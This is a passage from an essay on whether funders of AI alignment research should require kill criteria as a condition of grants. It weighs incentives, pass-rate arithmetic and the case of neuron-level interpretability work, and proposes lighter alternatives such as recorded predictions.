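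ARIA has asked for more in its recent calls for proposals. In 2025 it asked applicants for metrics, baselines and forecasts, which cover the observation and much of what a funder needs to set a threshold. Its 2026 call added negotiated milestones. Both calls leave out the consequence, which is easy to write but commits the funder to an unpleasant conversation.

### Whether funders should insist

The best argument for making a kill criterion a condition of funding is that nobody will want to write one later. Before the first payment, the researchers haven't spent years on the idea and can calmly discuss what failure would look like. Two years later, they want to keep their jobs, and the funder wants to defend its decision to fund them. Even ARPA-E's staff extended projects more often than they cut them. A written rule makes stopping the default, so anyone who wants to continue has to justify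 it.

Delay in ending an agenda that doesn't work may also do more harm in alignment than in other fields. If AI keeps improving quickly, two extra years use up limited time as well as money, and they occupy skilled researchers, who are scarce.

The best argument against requiring kill criteria is that the requirement would change what researchers propose. Those who need the grant will ask for easy tests. Suppose they negotiate one that 90 percent of viable agendas pass, along with 60 percent of the others. Most agendas would then pass, and passing would raise the chance that an agenda is viable from 30 percent to only 39 percent. The funder would learn little from the extra paperwork. Researchers whose ideas are hard to test may not apply at all.

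Neuron research illustrates how a strict kill criterion could end useful work. If OpenAI's 2023 project had needed to explain 20 percent of a model's neurons to continue, its result of 1.7 percent would have ended the work, and most people would have thought that was fair. But if Cammarata's later estimate is even roughly right, stopping would have been a mistake.

The argument for a kill criterion is stronger for large experimental agendas, where a funder can pay for proper tests. The invented agenda's $300,000 of testing is 5 percent of its budget, but many small grants are worth less than that in total. For small grants and most theoretical work, a funder could instead ask the researchers to write down what they expect to have found in a year and how surprised they would be to find nothing. A wrong prediction would not end the grant, but the researchers would have to explain it when they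 applied for more money.

A funder that doubts its exams could also write the criteria but not enforce them at first. It would privately record whether the criteria would have ended each agenda, make its funding decisions as usual, and check several years later which agendas had worked. It could then replace the guessed pass rates of 70 and 20 percent with measured ones. A funder with ten agendas would need a long time to learn much, so it would do better to pool its records with other funders.
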